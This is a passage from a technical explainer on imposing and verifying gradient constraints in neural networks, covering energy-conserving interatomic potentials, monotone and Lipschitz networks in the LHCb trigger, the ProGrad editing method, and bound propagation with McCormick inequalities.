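where Δt is the time step. N is larger the more times one can differentiate V and still get continuous, bounded results, and C_N depends on the size of those derivatives. Only the second part grows with T, and it grows slowly if V is very smooth.

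Fu and colleagues designed a model called eSEN to have a smooth energy, then changed one design choice at a time. They tested the versions in 88 constant-energy simulations of inorganic materials and organic molecules from outside the training data. Some results were:

| Version of eSEN | Force error, inorganic materials | Force error, organic molecules | Conserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 meV/Å | 6.36 meV/Å | Yes |
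| Direct forces | 43.62 meV/Å | 10.98 meV/Å | No |
| Limited number of neighbours | 44.11 meV/Å | 6.52 meV/Å | No |
| No smoothing at the cutoff distance | 44.69 meV/Å | 6.33 meV/Å | No |

The versions with limited neighbours or no smoothing also compute forces as gradients, and their errors are almost the same as the standard version's. But if a network uses only an atom's 20 nearest neighbours, for example, its predicted energy jumps when the 20th and 21st change places. The gradients on either side don't include the jump, so the forces leave out the work that crossing it should require.

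Fu and colleagues also found that lower test errors correlated more consistently with better predictions of physical properties among models that conserved energy. This is plausible for properties such as heat conduction in a crystal, which depends on the second and third derivatives of V. Small jumps or ripples in V barely change the energy but can make those derivatives very inaccurate. The models also differed in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that conserving energy caused the better predictions.

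### Combining both kinds of force

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network, so each simulation step typically takes two to three times as much computation, and training takes about three times as much. Developers can avoid much of this extra computation without giving up energy conservation.

Training on direct forces first can shorten the training of a model that computes forces as gradients. Bigi and colleagues trained a version of PET to output both an energy and direct forces, then fine-tuned it so that the gradient of its energy matched the correct forces. It took about a third of the time to become as accurate as a model trained only on gradients. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN on direct forces for 60 passes through the data, then on gradients for 40. It ended with a lower validation error than after 100 passes on gradients alone, and training took 40% less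 time. The finished models are fully conservative because, however they were trained, they compute forces as the gradient of an energy when in use.

Another way is to use both kinds of force in the same simulation, a technique called multiple time-stepping. The software applies the direct forces at every step. At every eighth step, it also computes the gradient forces and applies the difference between the two, multiplied by eight. In the swirl example, the particle would receive a small push c(−y, x) at each step and an opposite push eight times as large at every eighth step. These pushes almost cancel if the particle moves only a little between corrections.

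With this correction, PET kept the water at 300 K under the global thermostat, and hydrogen and oxygen had the same temperature within the statistical error. The simulation took about 18% longer than with direct forces alone, whereas computing gradients at every step took 92% longer. Correcting every 16 steps reduced the extra time to about 4%, but longer gaps between corrections can make the result less accurate.

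*Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (Gouraud, Cattin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to predict forces directly. This network has about 290,000 weights and learns to imitate the forces of a conservative model with 9.5 million. Its average error relative to the large model was 1.46 kcal/mol/Å, compared with 3.44 for the group's earlier small gradient-based network. The new scheme ran 15–30% faster than the old one. With another large model, MACE-OFF23, it ran 3.66 to 5.64 times as fast as an ordinary simulation.

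These speeds are limited because corrections that are too far apart can resonate with the molecules' vibrations and make the simulation unstable. Gouraud and colleagues raise this limit by making hydrogen atoms artificially heavier and increasing the friction on them, which slows and damps the fastest vibrations. They also rewind the simulation when the two networks' predictions differ too much.

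### Which forces for which task

Direct forces have advantages besides speed. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) reports that they sometimes give lower errors on energy and force benchmarks, possibly because the network can fit energies and forces independently. Bigi and colleagues note that the reference energies and forces can be slightly inconsistent with each other, especially for metals, in which case a conservative model cannot match both exactly.

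More accurate models also tend to be more nearly conservative, because the forces they imitate are conservative. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a version of PET with 730 million weights and used it to optimise 256,963 crystal structures with each kind of force. When they allowed deviations of up to 0.01 Å, 70% of the structures kept their original symmetry with gradient forces and 16% with direct forces. With a tolerance of 0.1 Å, the figures were 88% and 81%. The direct forces therefore mostly caused small distortions, which may be acceptable when screening many candidate materials.

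Non-conservative forces are only one source of these distortions. PET also has to learn from data that rotating a crystal leaves its energy unchanged, and averaging its predictions over rotated copies raised the 16% to 77%. Training on rotated examples can teach a network this symmetry, but nobody has found an equally simple way to teach it conservation. Developers could penalise the asymmetry of the Jacobian, but computing the full Jacobian takes a separate derivative calculation for each of the 3N coordinates.

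The large model's direct forces were less reliable for phonons, the collective vibrations of a crystal. Phonon calculations use the Jacobian of the forces, which should be symmetric. Even when the software made the Jacobian symmetric by averaging it with its transpose, direct forces tended to give significantly different vibration frequencies. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues consider gradient forces safer for phonons. They recommend direct forces mainly for pre-training or combined with a conservative model.

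Checking a finished model for asymmetry in J takes much less computation than penalising asymmetry during training, and needs no quantum-mechanical calculations. If J is symmetric, then u·Jw = w·Ju for any two directions u and w. Estimating each side takes two force evaluations, however many atoms there are. In the swirl example with u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the two sides are −0.01 and 0.01. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) combined this test with 13 others and scored 64 published models on a scale from 0 to 1.

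Direct-force models scored at most 0.20 on the symmetry test. The general-purpose model ORB-v3 has a direct-force version, which scored 0.13, and a gradient version, which scored 0.42. On a second test, which compares the force along a stretched bond with the slope of the energy, the two versions scored 0.21 and 0.82. The gradient version should score 1 on both tests in exact arithmetic, but rounding and finite differences lower the scores of models that use single-precision arithmetic, so Hänseroth and Dreßler treat those scores as lower bounds.

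They consider direct forces a reasonable choice for fast screening, or for very long simulations with periodic corrections. But the experiments on water give a strong reason to use gradients for an uncorrected simulation at constant energy, or for measuring how fast molecules diffuse or vibrate.

A simulation with conservative forces can still fail if the energy is wrong. Hänseroth and Dreßler used three methods to fine-tune a gradient-based model on 572 calculations for molybdenum disulfide, a layered crystal. The version with the lowest force error on held-out data passed the conservation tests. But when they used it to simulate a crystal of sulfur rings at 300 K, the temperature reached nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The training data covered only molybdenum disulfide, so the model could learn a badly wrong energy for other materials.

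### Hamiltonian networks

Mechanics has a more general version of the same idea. The Hamiltonian H(q, p) of a system gives its energy as a function of its positions q and momenta p. The gradient of H determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

In 2019, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski proposed Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn H from examples of motion. Automatic differentiation gives the two partial derivatives, and training makes them match the observed rates of change. By the chain rule,

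dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0,

so the predicted motion conserves the learned H whatever weights the network has. A network that predicted dq/dt and dp/dt directly would have no such guarantee.

Interatomic potentials are a special case. For particles of mass 1, momentum equals velocity, so dq/dt = p. H must then be ½‖p‖² + V(q), which makes the other equation dp/dt = −∇V, the gradient force. No V can produce the swirl, so the particle on the spring has no Hamiltonian of this form. Bigi and colleagues point out that the theorem that all atoms have the same average temperature assumes a Hamiltonian. This helps explain why hydrogen and oxygen settled at different temperatures under direct forces.

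For a pendulum in suitable units, H = ½p² + 1 − cos q, where q is the angle. If a network learned a version of H with gravity 1% too strong, the pendulum would swing slightly too fast, but its swings would not gradually grow or die down. As with atoms, this is exact only in continuous time, and a simulation also needs a smooth H and a suitable method for taking finite steps. A real pendulum's swings die down because friction removes energy, which a Hamiltonian network cannot reproduce unless the developer adds a separate friction term.

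## How can a gradient constraint be imposed on a network?

A network that computes forces as the gradient of an energy conserves energy whatever its weights are, so training cannot break the constraint. Few other gradient constraints have such a convenient formula. For the rest, a developer can penalise violations during training, choose an architecture that makes them impossible, or edit the weights of a trained network. Tao and Thakur's ProGrad method takes the last approach.

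| Method | What it guarantees | Where | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training loss | Nothing | Nowhere | Slower training, and a penalty weight to choose |
| Non-negative weights | The sign of chosen slopes | Every input | Some functions that meet the constraint are out of reach |
| Limits on the size of the weights | A Lipschitz bound | Every input | The network's slopes often stay well below the bound |
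| Editing with ProGrad | Linear inequalities on the Jacobian | Listed inputs | Solving a linear program, and sometimes a loss of accuracy |

### Differentiating through a gradient

Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating twice. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes the input gradient. Because the penalty depends on that gradient, a second backward pass must go through both earlier passes to compute how the penalty changes with each weight. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) called this double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*. They added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual loss to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, and their networks became better at recognising new characters.

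For a single unit f(x) = v·H(wx + b), the slope is s = v·w·H′(wx + b). If the penalty is s², its derivatives with respect to the weight w and the bias b are

∂(s²)/∂w = 2s·v·(H′ + wx·H″) and ∂(s²)/∂b = 2s·v·w·H″.

If H is a ReLU, its second derivative H″ is zero away from the kink, so the penalty's derivative with respect to the bias b is also zero. The penalty therefore changes the weights but not the bias, which sets where the unit switches on.

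For example, the two-unit network from the first section, f = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has the gradient (4, −5) at (1, 0.5). Suppose the slope along x₂ must be at least −3. Lowering the second unit's bias by slightly more than 0.5 would switch that unit off and change the gradient to (6, −3), which meets the requirement. But a small change in the bias leaves the slope at −5, so the penalty's derivative with respect to the bias is zero and the penalty does not move the bias during training. Smooth units such as tanh do not have this problem.

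Sobolev training uses the same machinery to fit known slopes. Its loss is

average of (N(x) − f(x))² + average of ‖∇N(x) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where N is the network and f is the function it should reproduce. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their slopes as well as their values. The method suits cases where the slopes come from a formula or a simulator, because measurements seldom include them. The penalties on an expert's masked features and on the residual of a physical equation also require differentiating through a gradient.

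A penalty is attractive mainly because it works with almost any differentiable network and any condition that a developer can write as a formula, including one with second derivatives. It is also useful when the developer's knowledge is imprecise, because the data can partly override the penalty.

### Why violations remain

The data can also override a constraint that should have been absolute. Suppose a linear model of flat prices has a slope w along floor area, and its error on some noisy data is (w + 0.2)², so the data favour a slope of −0.2. If the developer adds the penalty λw² whenever w is negative, the total is smallest at

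w = −0.2/(1 + λ).

With λ = 9, the slope is −0.02, and no finite λ makes it zero. With the penalty λ|w| instead, the best slope is exactly zero once λ reaches 0.4. In a deep network, however, nobody knows in advance how large λ must be, training may stop before it reaches the minimum, and the penalty applies only at the sampled inputs.

Violations can remain even if the data and the constraint agree. Tao and Thakur trained a network to reproduce the function

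f(x) = −x cos x + sin x, with slope f′(x) = x sin x,

for x between 0 and 3π. Because a sine lies between −1 and 1, the slope always lies between −x and x, and they required the same of the network. They used the Sobolev loss on 2,048 points. The trained network's slope had a root-mean-square error of about 0.065, which is small compared with slopes of up to about 8. Yet it broke the limits at 4.30% of the points, or 88 of them.

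The true slope reaches a limit at π/2, 3π/2 and 5π/2, where sin x is 1 or −1. Near those points, even a slight error in the wrong direction violates the limit. More accurate training would make the violations smaller, but about half of all errors at such a point would still be violations if their signs were random. Safety limits often create this situation because the most efficient behaviour tends to lie right at the limit, as when a car brakes as late as it safely can.

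### Non-negative weights

An architecture can rule out a negative slope. In the network f(x) = v · ReLU(Wx + b) + c, the slope along income is the sum of vₖWₖ₁ over the units that are on, where Wₖ₁ is unit k's weight on income. If no vₖ or Wₖ₁ is negative, the slope cannot be negative, whichever units are on, so raising any applicant's income never lowers their score. The first-layer weights on other inputs, such as missed payments, can still have either sign. In a deeper network, all weights after the first layer have to be non-negative. A developer can ensure this by storing each of these weights as the square of an adjustable number.

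The drawback is that a ReLU network of this kind is always convex, meaning that along any straight line its graph can bend only upwards. The smoke alarm min(x₁ + x₂, 1) never falls when a reading rises, so it meets the sign constraint, but it bends downwards when it reaches its ceiling. As both readings rise together from 0 to 1, the alarm's output is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 1 at the end. If a convex function is within e of the correct output at both ends, its value halfway is at most 0.5 + e. To be within e halfway too, its value there must be at least 1 − e, so e must be at least 0.25, however many units the network has and however long it is trained.

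The exact formula for the alarm, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), has negative weights in both layers, and their product is positive. Forbidding negative weights therefore excludes many networks that satisfy the constraint. Activation functions with both convex and concave parts, such as tanh, avoid the restriction to convex functions.

### Limits on the size of the weights

Limiting how much each layer can magnify a change gives the network a Lipschitz bound. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures a change in the input by the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. In the first layer, it limits the size of each weight. If no weight exceeds k₁ in size and the input changes by a total of δ, no unit changes by more than k₁δ. In each later layer, it limits the sum of the absolute weights entering a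 unit. If that sum is at most k₂ in the second layer, no unit there changes by more than k₂k₁δ, and so on. The product of the limits is a Lipschitz constant K for the whole network.

This bound can be loose. In the two-unit network, the largest first-layer weight is 2 and the absolute values of the output weights add up to 5, so the bound is 10. The steepest slope along any input is only 6. To guarantee a slope of at most 1, the developer would divide the output weights by 10, which reduces the steepest slope to 0.6 and leaves 40% of the allowed slope unused. In deeper networks, the gap can multiply from layer to layer.

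Choosing a different unit can reduce this waste. A ReLU network computes the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two output weights add up to 2, so the bound is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1 in size. Casais Vidal and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which sorts the values in small groups of units. Sorting x and −x puts |x| in one position, and a single output weight of 1 passes it on, so the bound is 1. Sorting never increases the largest change among the values, so it does not raise the Lipschitz constant.

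Adding a linear term can also make a network with a Lipschitz bound monotone without requiring it to be convex. If g has slopes between −K and K, then g(x) + Kx₁ has a slope between 0 and 2K along x₁, so it never falls as x₁ rises. g can contain negative weights, and the added term changes the slope only along the inputs the developer chooses.

Constraining a network's outputs does not by itself constrain its gradients, because an output can stay within its limits while changing steeply. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that outputs satisfy linear inequalities, but its final layer leaves an output unchanged wherever it already satisfies them. With limits of ±1, the output 0.01·sin(10,000x) would therefore be left unchanged, even though its slope reaches 100. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends such layers to nonlinear constraints on outputs.

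### A particle-physics trigger

The LHCb experiment at CERN uses networks with these constraints in its trigger, the software that decides in real time which proton collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. The trigger receives about 30 million collisions a second and has to reduce the volume of data by a factor of about 400 (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023, *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*).

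One part of it, the topological trigger, looks for particles containing a beauty quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. Delaney and colleagues use networks with four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units, based on the architecture in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). The network that examines pairs of particle tracks has nine inputs, and its score never falls when any of four of these inputs rises. Three of the four measure momentum across the beam, and the other measures how clearly the tracks miss the point of collision. A separate Lipschitz bound prevents the score from changing much when the inputs vary within the detector's measurement error.

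The sign constraint is mainly meant to help detect undiscovered particles, which might travel unusually far before they decay. The training data contain few examples like them. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) reports that a conventional network learned to reject a region with large displacement, and so lost genuine signals there. Delaney and colleagues compared their network with an unconstrained one of the same size on simulated decays of a kind absent from training. The constrained network kept more of the particles that travelled far and about as many of the rest. It still lost some at the greatest distances, because the sign constraint covers only four inputs and the others can look more like background there.

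Both constraints were applied together in the comparison, so it does not show how much each contributed. Still, the result suggests that losing flexibility need not reduce accuracy when the constraints match the physics. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) confirms that LHCb adopted the network for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022, and reports that it performed better than the decision trees it replaced.

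LHCb has also deployed Lipschitz networks that identify muons and electrons. The muon network has only five layers of width 10, and the electron network only four of width 12. Casais Vidal and colleagues reapply the weight limits at every training step, so the Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. They chose the smallest Lipschitz constant that did not reduce accuracy on held-out simulated data. In simulation, both networks distinguished particles better overall than the simple cuts used before, although the muon network had no clear advantage at low momentum.

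Their bound applies to rescaled inputs, and they take the logarithm of most inputs before rescaling. The slope of log x is 1/x, so the same bound allows a much steeper response to a raw measurement when the measurement is small. A developer who needs a limit in physical units has to convert the bound.

### How ProGrad edits a network

ProGrad starts from a trained network, a list of inputs and a set of linear inequalities on the Jacobian at each input. It looks for the smallest change in the weights that satisfies all the inequalities. The exact problem is NP-hard because the gradient contains products of weights from different layers and jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off. ProGrad avoids both difficulties by restricting which weight changes it considers.

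Take the two-unit network again, with the requirement that its slope along x₂ be at least −3 at (1, 0.5). ProGrad would proceed as follows:

1. Run the network at the listed input and record the activation pattern. Here both units are on.
2. Fix the output weights at 3 and −2, and treat the hidden layer's weights and all the biases as unknowns. The network becomes 3·ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b₁) − 2·ReLU(d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + b₂) + c.
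3. Write the gradient for the recorded pattern. The slope along x₂ is 3a₂ − 2d₂, which is linear in the unknowns. It would contain products of unknowns if the output weights could change too.
4. Add conditions that preserve the pattern: a₁ + 0.5a₂ + b₁ > 0 and d₁ + 0.5d₂ + b₂ > 0.
5. Minimise the total change in the unknowns, subject to these conditions and to 3a₂ − 2d₂ ≥ −3.

Everything in the last step is linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If the size of an edit is the sum of the absolute changes, the best solution raises a₂ from −1 to −1/3, a change of about 0.67. This makes the slope exactly −3 and raises the output at this input from 3.5 to 4.5. The output is also linear in the unknowns, so the developer can add a condition that keeps it at 3.5, which increases the total change to 1.

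The solution is the smallest edit that preserves the activation pattern, but a smaller edit exists. As shown above, lowering b₂ by slightly more than 0.5 also gives a slope of −3. ProGrad cannot find this edit because the edit switches the second unit off, which changes the pattern.

An edit may also exist even when the program is infeasible. At the input (0, 0.5), both units are off, so the gradient is (0, 0) whatever the hidden weights are. If the developer requires a slope of at least 1 along x₁, the program has no solution. But raising b₁ by slightly more than 0.5 would switch the first unit on and give a slope of 6. Tao and Thakur let the developer choose which pattern to fix, so the developer could try others, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of units.

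The method can edit large networks because the developer can freeze all but the last few layers, and the program then grows with the size of the edited layers and the number of listed inputs.

### Two earlier editing methods

The idea of fixing the pattern comes from a method for editing outputs. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) noticed that changing the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones, creates no products of unknowns. Their tool, APRNN, could for example make a network classify a listed set of photographs correctly. It could also cover a whole region, but only by working from the region's corners, and a 100-dimensional box has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

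In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur removed that obstacle for constraints on outputs. Their tool, PREPARED, bounds the outputs over a region of inputs by functions of the unknown weights. For example, if an input lies between 1 and 3 and its weight is w, their product is at most the larger of w and 3w. A linear program can express this by requiring an upper bound to be at least w and at least 3w. PREPARED solved all 423 problems drawn from a verification competition, each with a single violated property. Two methods that alternated editing with verification solved 185 and 117 within the ten-minute limit.

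PREPARED does not handle gradients. Tao and Thakur suggest adapting its ideas so that ProGrad can cover regions, which would be harder because one region can contain many activation patterns. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) also certifies edits over continuous regions, for networks with one hidden layer, but it certifies that skills are removed or preserved and does not cover gradients.

### Grad-CAM on photographs

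In their largest experiment, Tao and Thakur edited two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and ResNet-50. They chose photographs that a network classified correctly when clean but incorrectly when noise was added. They used the Grad-CAM map of each clean photograph as the target for the map of its noisy version. After rescaling both maps to run from 0 to 1, they required every value to be within 0.01 of the target for 100 photographs, or within 0.05 for 1,000.

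They compared ProGrad with EWA, SWA and SSWA, three versions of a fine-tuning method that penalises differences between maps. Each cell in the table gives the share of constraints met, followed by accuracy on the standard ImageNet validation photographs.

| Method | ResNet-152, 100 photographs | ResNet-152, 1,000 photographs | ResNet-50, 100 photographs | ResNet-50, 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
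| None | 7.06%; 78.31% | 30.85%; 78.31% | 7.35%; 76.13% | 31.21%; 76.13% |
| EWA | 6.61%; 77.27% | 30.47%; 73.32% | 5.39%; 73.42% | 23.84%; 65.86% |
| SWA | 6.27%; 77.79% | 34.34%; 76.55% | 6.80%; 75.24% | 31.64%; 73.67% |
| SSWA | 6.37%; 77.79% | 34.32%; 76.56% | 6.71%; 75.25% | 31.67%; 73.72% |
| ProGrad | 100%; 78.08% | 100%; 77.43% | 100%; 75.38% | 100%; 74.33% |

ProGrad met every constraint and lost less accuracy than the other methods. With 1,000 photographs, accuracy fell by 0.88 percentage points for ResNet-152 and 1.80 for ResNet-50. The edits took between 22 minutes and almost four hours.

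The share of constraints met understates how much the penalties helped, because a value that moves from 0.3 to 0.06 away from its target still counts as a failure. On ResNet-152 with 1,000 photographs, SWA raised the lowest cosine similarity between any map and its target from 25% to 66%, and ProGrad raised it to 99%, where 100% means that the map is proportional to its target.

The program had many more weights to adjust than values to match, which may explain why it had a solution. The last layer of either network has 2,048 weights for each class, while a Grad-CAM map has 7 × 7 = 49 values. With 1,000 photographs from 200 classes, an average class has five maps, or 245 values to match.

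The effect on other photographs was modest. Tao and Thakur tested the edited ResNet-152 on 4,000 similar photographs with other levels of noise, using a looser tolerance of 0.1. It met 42.35% of the constraints, compared with 32.98% before editing and 36.16% for the best of the other methods.

Their tables give accuracy on standard photographs but not on the noisy ones they edited, so the experiment does not show whether correcting a map also corrected the answer. Grad-CAM does not use pixel gradients, so the edits did not directly constrain them.

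### Integrated Gradients on language models

For the next experiment, Tao and Thakur edited two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They chose sentences that the small model got wrong and a larger model of the same family, with about 8 billion weights, got right. They required the small model's Integrated Gradients to match the larger model's, within 0.05 for 100 sentences or 0.1 for 200, again after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients is a weighted sum of gradients, so it is linear in the unknown weights whenever those gradients are.

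The alternatives were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on desired answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer one answer to another. Each cell again shows the constraints met and the accuracy.

| Method | Llama, 100 sentences | Llama, 200 sentences | Qwen, 100 sentences | Qwen, 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.45%; 60.55% | 38.15%; 60.55% | 26.55%; 85.89% | 35.73%; 85.89% |
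| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.67%; 49.08% | 67.07%; 50.92% | 29.51%; 89.22% | 37.75%; 51.03% |
| Preference optimisation | 51.70%; 50.92% | 65.88%; 50.92% | 32.18%; 50.92% | 37.72%; 50.92% |
| ProGrad | 100%; 60.67% | 100%; 59.63% | 100%; 88.19% | 100%; 88.07% |

ProGrad again met every constraint, in 9 to 32 minutes. It improved Qwen's accuracy by more than two percentage points and hardly changed Llama's.

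The alternatives are weak baselines. The validation set contains 444 positive and 428 negative sentences, so a model that always answers "positive" scores 50.92% and one that always answers "negative" scores 49.08%. Six of the eight results for the alternatives equal one of these figures, which suggests that training had left those models giving the same answer to every sentence. Tao and Thakur searched over training settings and reported the run that met the most constraints, not the most accurate one. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning does not control attributions, but it does not show how well a penalty on the attributions would have worked.

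Rescaling also weakens the constraint. Suppose three words have attributions of −3, 0 and 1 in the larger model and 1, 4 and 5 in the smaller one. Both lists become 0, 0.75 and 1 after rescaling, so the constraint holds exactly, even though the first word counts against the answer in the larger model and in favour of it in the smaller one.

The guarantee also concerns a 25-step approximation of Integrated Gradients, computed with 16-bit numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* warns that a proof about exact weights may not hold for the running program if it leaves no margin for rounding. For the paper's own 64-bit models, the difference is about 10⁻¹³. The 16-bit format in the language-model experiment keeps between two and three significant digits, so a developer would need a much larger margin.

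### The function of one variable

In their remaining experiment, Tao and Thakur applied ProGrad to the network trained on −x cos x + sin x. The edit took 10 seconds and reduced the share of the 2,048 points with violations from 4.30% to zero. The root-mean-square error of the slope fell from about 0.065 to 0.010, and that of the output from about 0.042 to 0.004.

The constraint probably contributed little to the improvement in accuracy. In this experiment, the program minimised the distance from the correct values and slopes instead of the change in the weights, so it also refitted the last layer to the target function with an exact solver. Refitting the layer the same way without the constraint would show how much the constraint contributed, but Tao and Thakur did not include that comparison.

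### How far the evidence reaches

In all three experiments, Tao and Thakur edited only the last layer. No ReLU follows that layer, so editing it cannot change the activation pattern, and the program needs no conditions to preserve the pattern. This is also why the method worked on the tanh network in the last experiment. Without these conditions, the results are stronger in one respect, because the solution is the best edit of that layer within the limits on the weight changes. But the conditions are the main theoretical contribution, and the experiments did not test them or show how often they would make a problem infeasible in deeper layers.

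The experiment on a function of one variable is also the only evidence for control and physics. ProGrad could in principle impose a barrier condition at a listed state. Once the developer has chosen an allowed action u, the requirement ∇B·f + ∇B·g·u + γB ≥ 0 is linear in the gradient and the value of B, and ProGrad accepts constraints that combine the two. However, the safety proof requires the condition to hold throughout the region, and no experiment tested an edited network in a feedback loop. Others cannot easily run such a test with the original software, because intellectual property restrictions prevented Tao and Thakur from releasing their code.

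They also warn that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with a network's explanations. Such tampering might barely reduce accuracy. When they made ResNet-152 produce prescribed maps for 100 photographs, its accuracy fell by only 0.23 percentage points. A lender could similarly edit a credit model so that its attributions for a set of test applicants gave no weight to their postcodes, while its decisions hardly changed. An auditor who suspects this should compute the explanations for applicants the lender did not choose, and test whether changing the postcodes changes the decisions.

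## How can a gradient constraint be proved between the tested points?

ProGrad guarantees a gradient constraint only at the inputs on its list. To prove it throughout a region, a developer needs bounds on the gradient that hold at every input there. A verifier computes these bounds by following a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The calculation is much the same whether the gradient serves as an explanation, a safety condition or part of a physical law.

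### What sampling can miss

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, estimated the largest residual of a published PINN from random samples. The network solves the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater, in 0.0027 seconds, compared with about 60 seconds for a conventional solver. The largest residual was 0.0011 with 10,000 sample points, which suggests an excellent solution, but 21.09 with a million points.

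Suppose the large residuals occupy one part in 100,000 of the region. Then 10,000 random points have about a 90% chance of missing that part entirely, while at least one of a million points would almost certainly land in it. But if that part were a thousand times smaller, a million points would miss it 99% of the time. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point, that a small residual at finitely many samples is not a certificate.

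Testing sample points can prove a constraint if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient changes between them. Suppose the slope is at least 0.05 at points spaced 0.01 apart, and the curvature never exceeds 10. Every location between two tested points is within 0.005 of one of them, so the slope can fall by at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 and stays non-negative. However, the curvature limit must itself be proved for the whole region, and a ReLU network has no such limit at its kinks.

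### Following an interval through a network

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every quantity in a network over a region. The simplest version uses intervals. To bound a gradient, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the interval of each input and compute the lowest and highest value that can enter each unit.
2. Bound each unit's slope. A ReLU has slope 1 if the value entering it is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. Otherwise, the slope may be anything from 0 to 1.
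3. Multiply these slopes by the weights, layer by layer, as the chain rule requires, and keep the lowest and highest possible result each time.

A developer might want to prove that the output of the network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) never decreases as x rises from −0.5 to 2. This is true because the slope is 0 below x = 0, 3 between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. But over the whole interval, the first unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 2 and the second's from −1.5 to 1, so either unit may be on or off. Treating the units separately therefore gives a lower bound on the slope of 3·0 − 2·1 = −2 and an upper bound of 3·1 − 2·0 = 3.

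A slope of −2 would require the second unit to be on while the first is off. That is impossible, because x cannot be above 1 and below 0 at once, but intervals keep no record of how the two units depend on the same input. Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem:

| Region | Slope of first unit | Slope of second unit | Limits on the slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 3 |
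| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

Neither half allows a negative slope, so f never decreases anywhere in the region. The proof also covers the kinks, because the limits include every slope from 0 to 1 for a unit that might be switching there.

The first attempt failed to prove the constraint, but this doesn't mean the network violates it. Limits of this kind always contain the true slopes, but they may also contain slopes that never occur. A lower limit of zero therefore proves that no slope is negative, while a lower limit of −2 doesn't establish whether negative slopes occur.

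### The McCormick inequalities

In a deeper network, the gradient is a product of several layer Jacobians. Vertovec and colleagues start with the last layer's Jacobian and multiply in one earlier layer's at a time. Each entry of the result is a sum of products ab, where a comes from the later layers, b comes from the earlier layer, and both vary over the region.

Suppose a = 2 + x and b = 2 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each factor lies between 1 and 3, so interval arithmetic bounds the product between 1 and 9. The true product is 4 − x², which lies between 3 and 4. The interval bounds are loose because they include the cases where both factors are 1 or both are 3, which no single value of x can produce.

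McCormick published a better way to bound products in 1976. If a lies between l_a and u_a, and b lies between l_b and u_b, then a − l_a and b − l_b are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives the first of the four inequalities below, and the other pairs of differences give the rest:

ab ≥ l_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·l_b

ab ≥ u_b·a + u_a·b − u_a·u_b

ab ≤ l_b·a + u_a·b − u_a·l_b

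ab ≤ u_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·u_b

The right-hand sides contain no product of a and b, so they are linear in both. In the example, the first inequality gives ab ≥ a + b − 1 = 3, which is exact. The two upper limits are 5 − 2x and 5 + 2x, and their average, which is 5 at every x, is also a valid upper limit. The product therefore lies between 3 and 5, a much narrower range than 1 to 9. Vertovec and colleagues used this equally weighted average in all their experiments.

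### Limits that depend on the input

The example works because a and b are known as functions of x. With only their intervals, the McCormick inequalities would again give limits of 1 and 9. Verifiers therefore carry limits through the network as linear functions of the input, such as "at least 2x − 1 and at most 2x + 1". CROWN, a verifier that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this for a network's outputs, and later verifiers extend it to gradients.

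The car from the section on safe control shows the benefit of linear limits over intervals. Its barrier function is B = d − v²/10, and under full braking dB/dt = −v + v = 0. For speeds between 9 and 10 m/s, intervals bound the first term by −10 and −9 and the second by 9 and 10, so dB/dt could be anything from −1 to 1. With α(B) = B, the lower bound of −1 proves the barrier condition only where B ≥ 1. Linear limits let the two terms cancel, which proves the condition wherever B ≥ 0.

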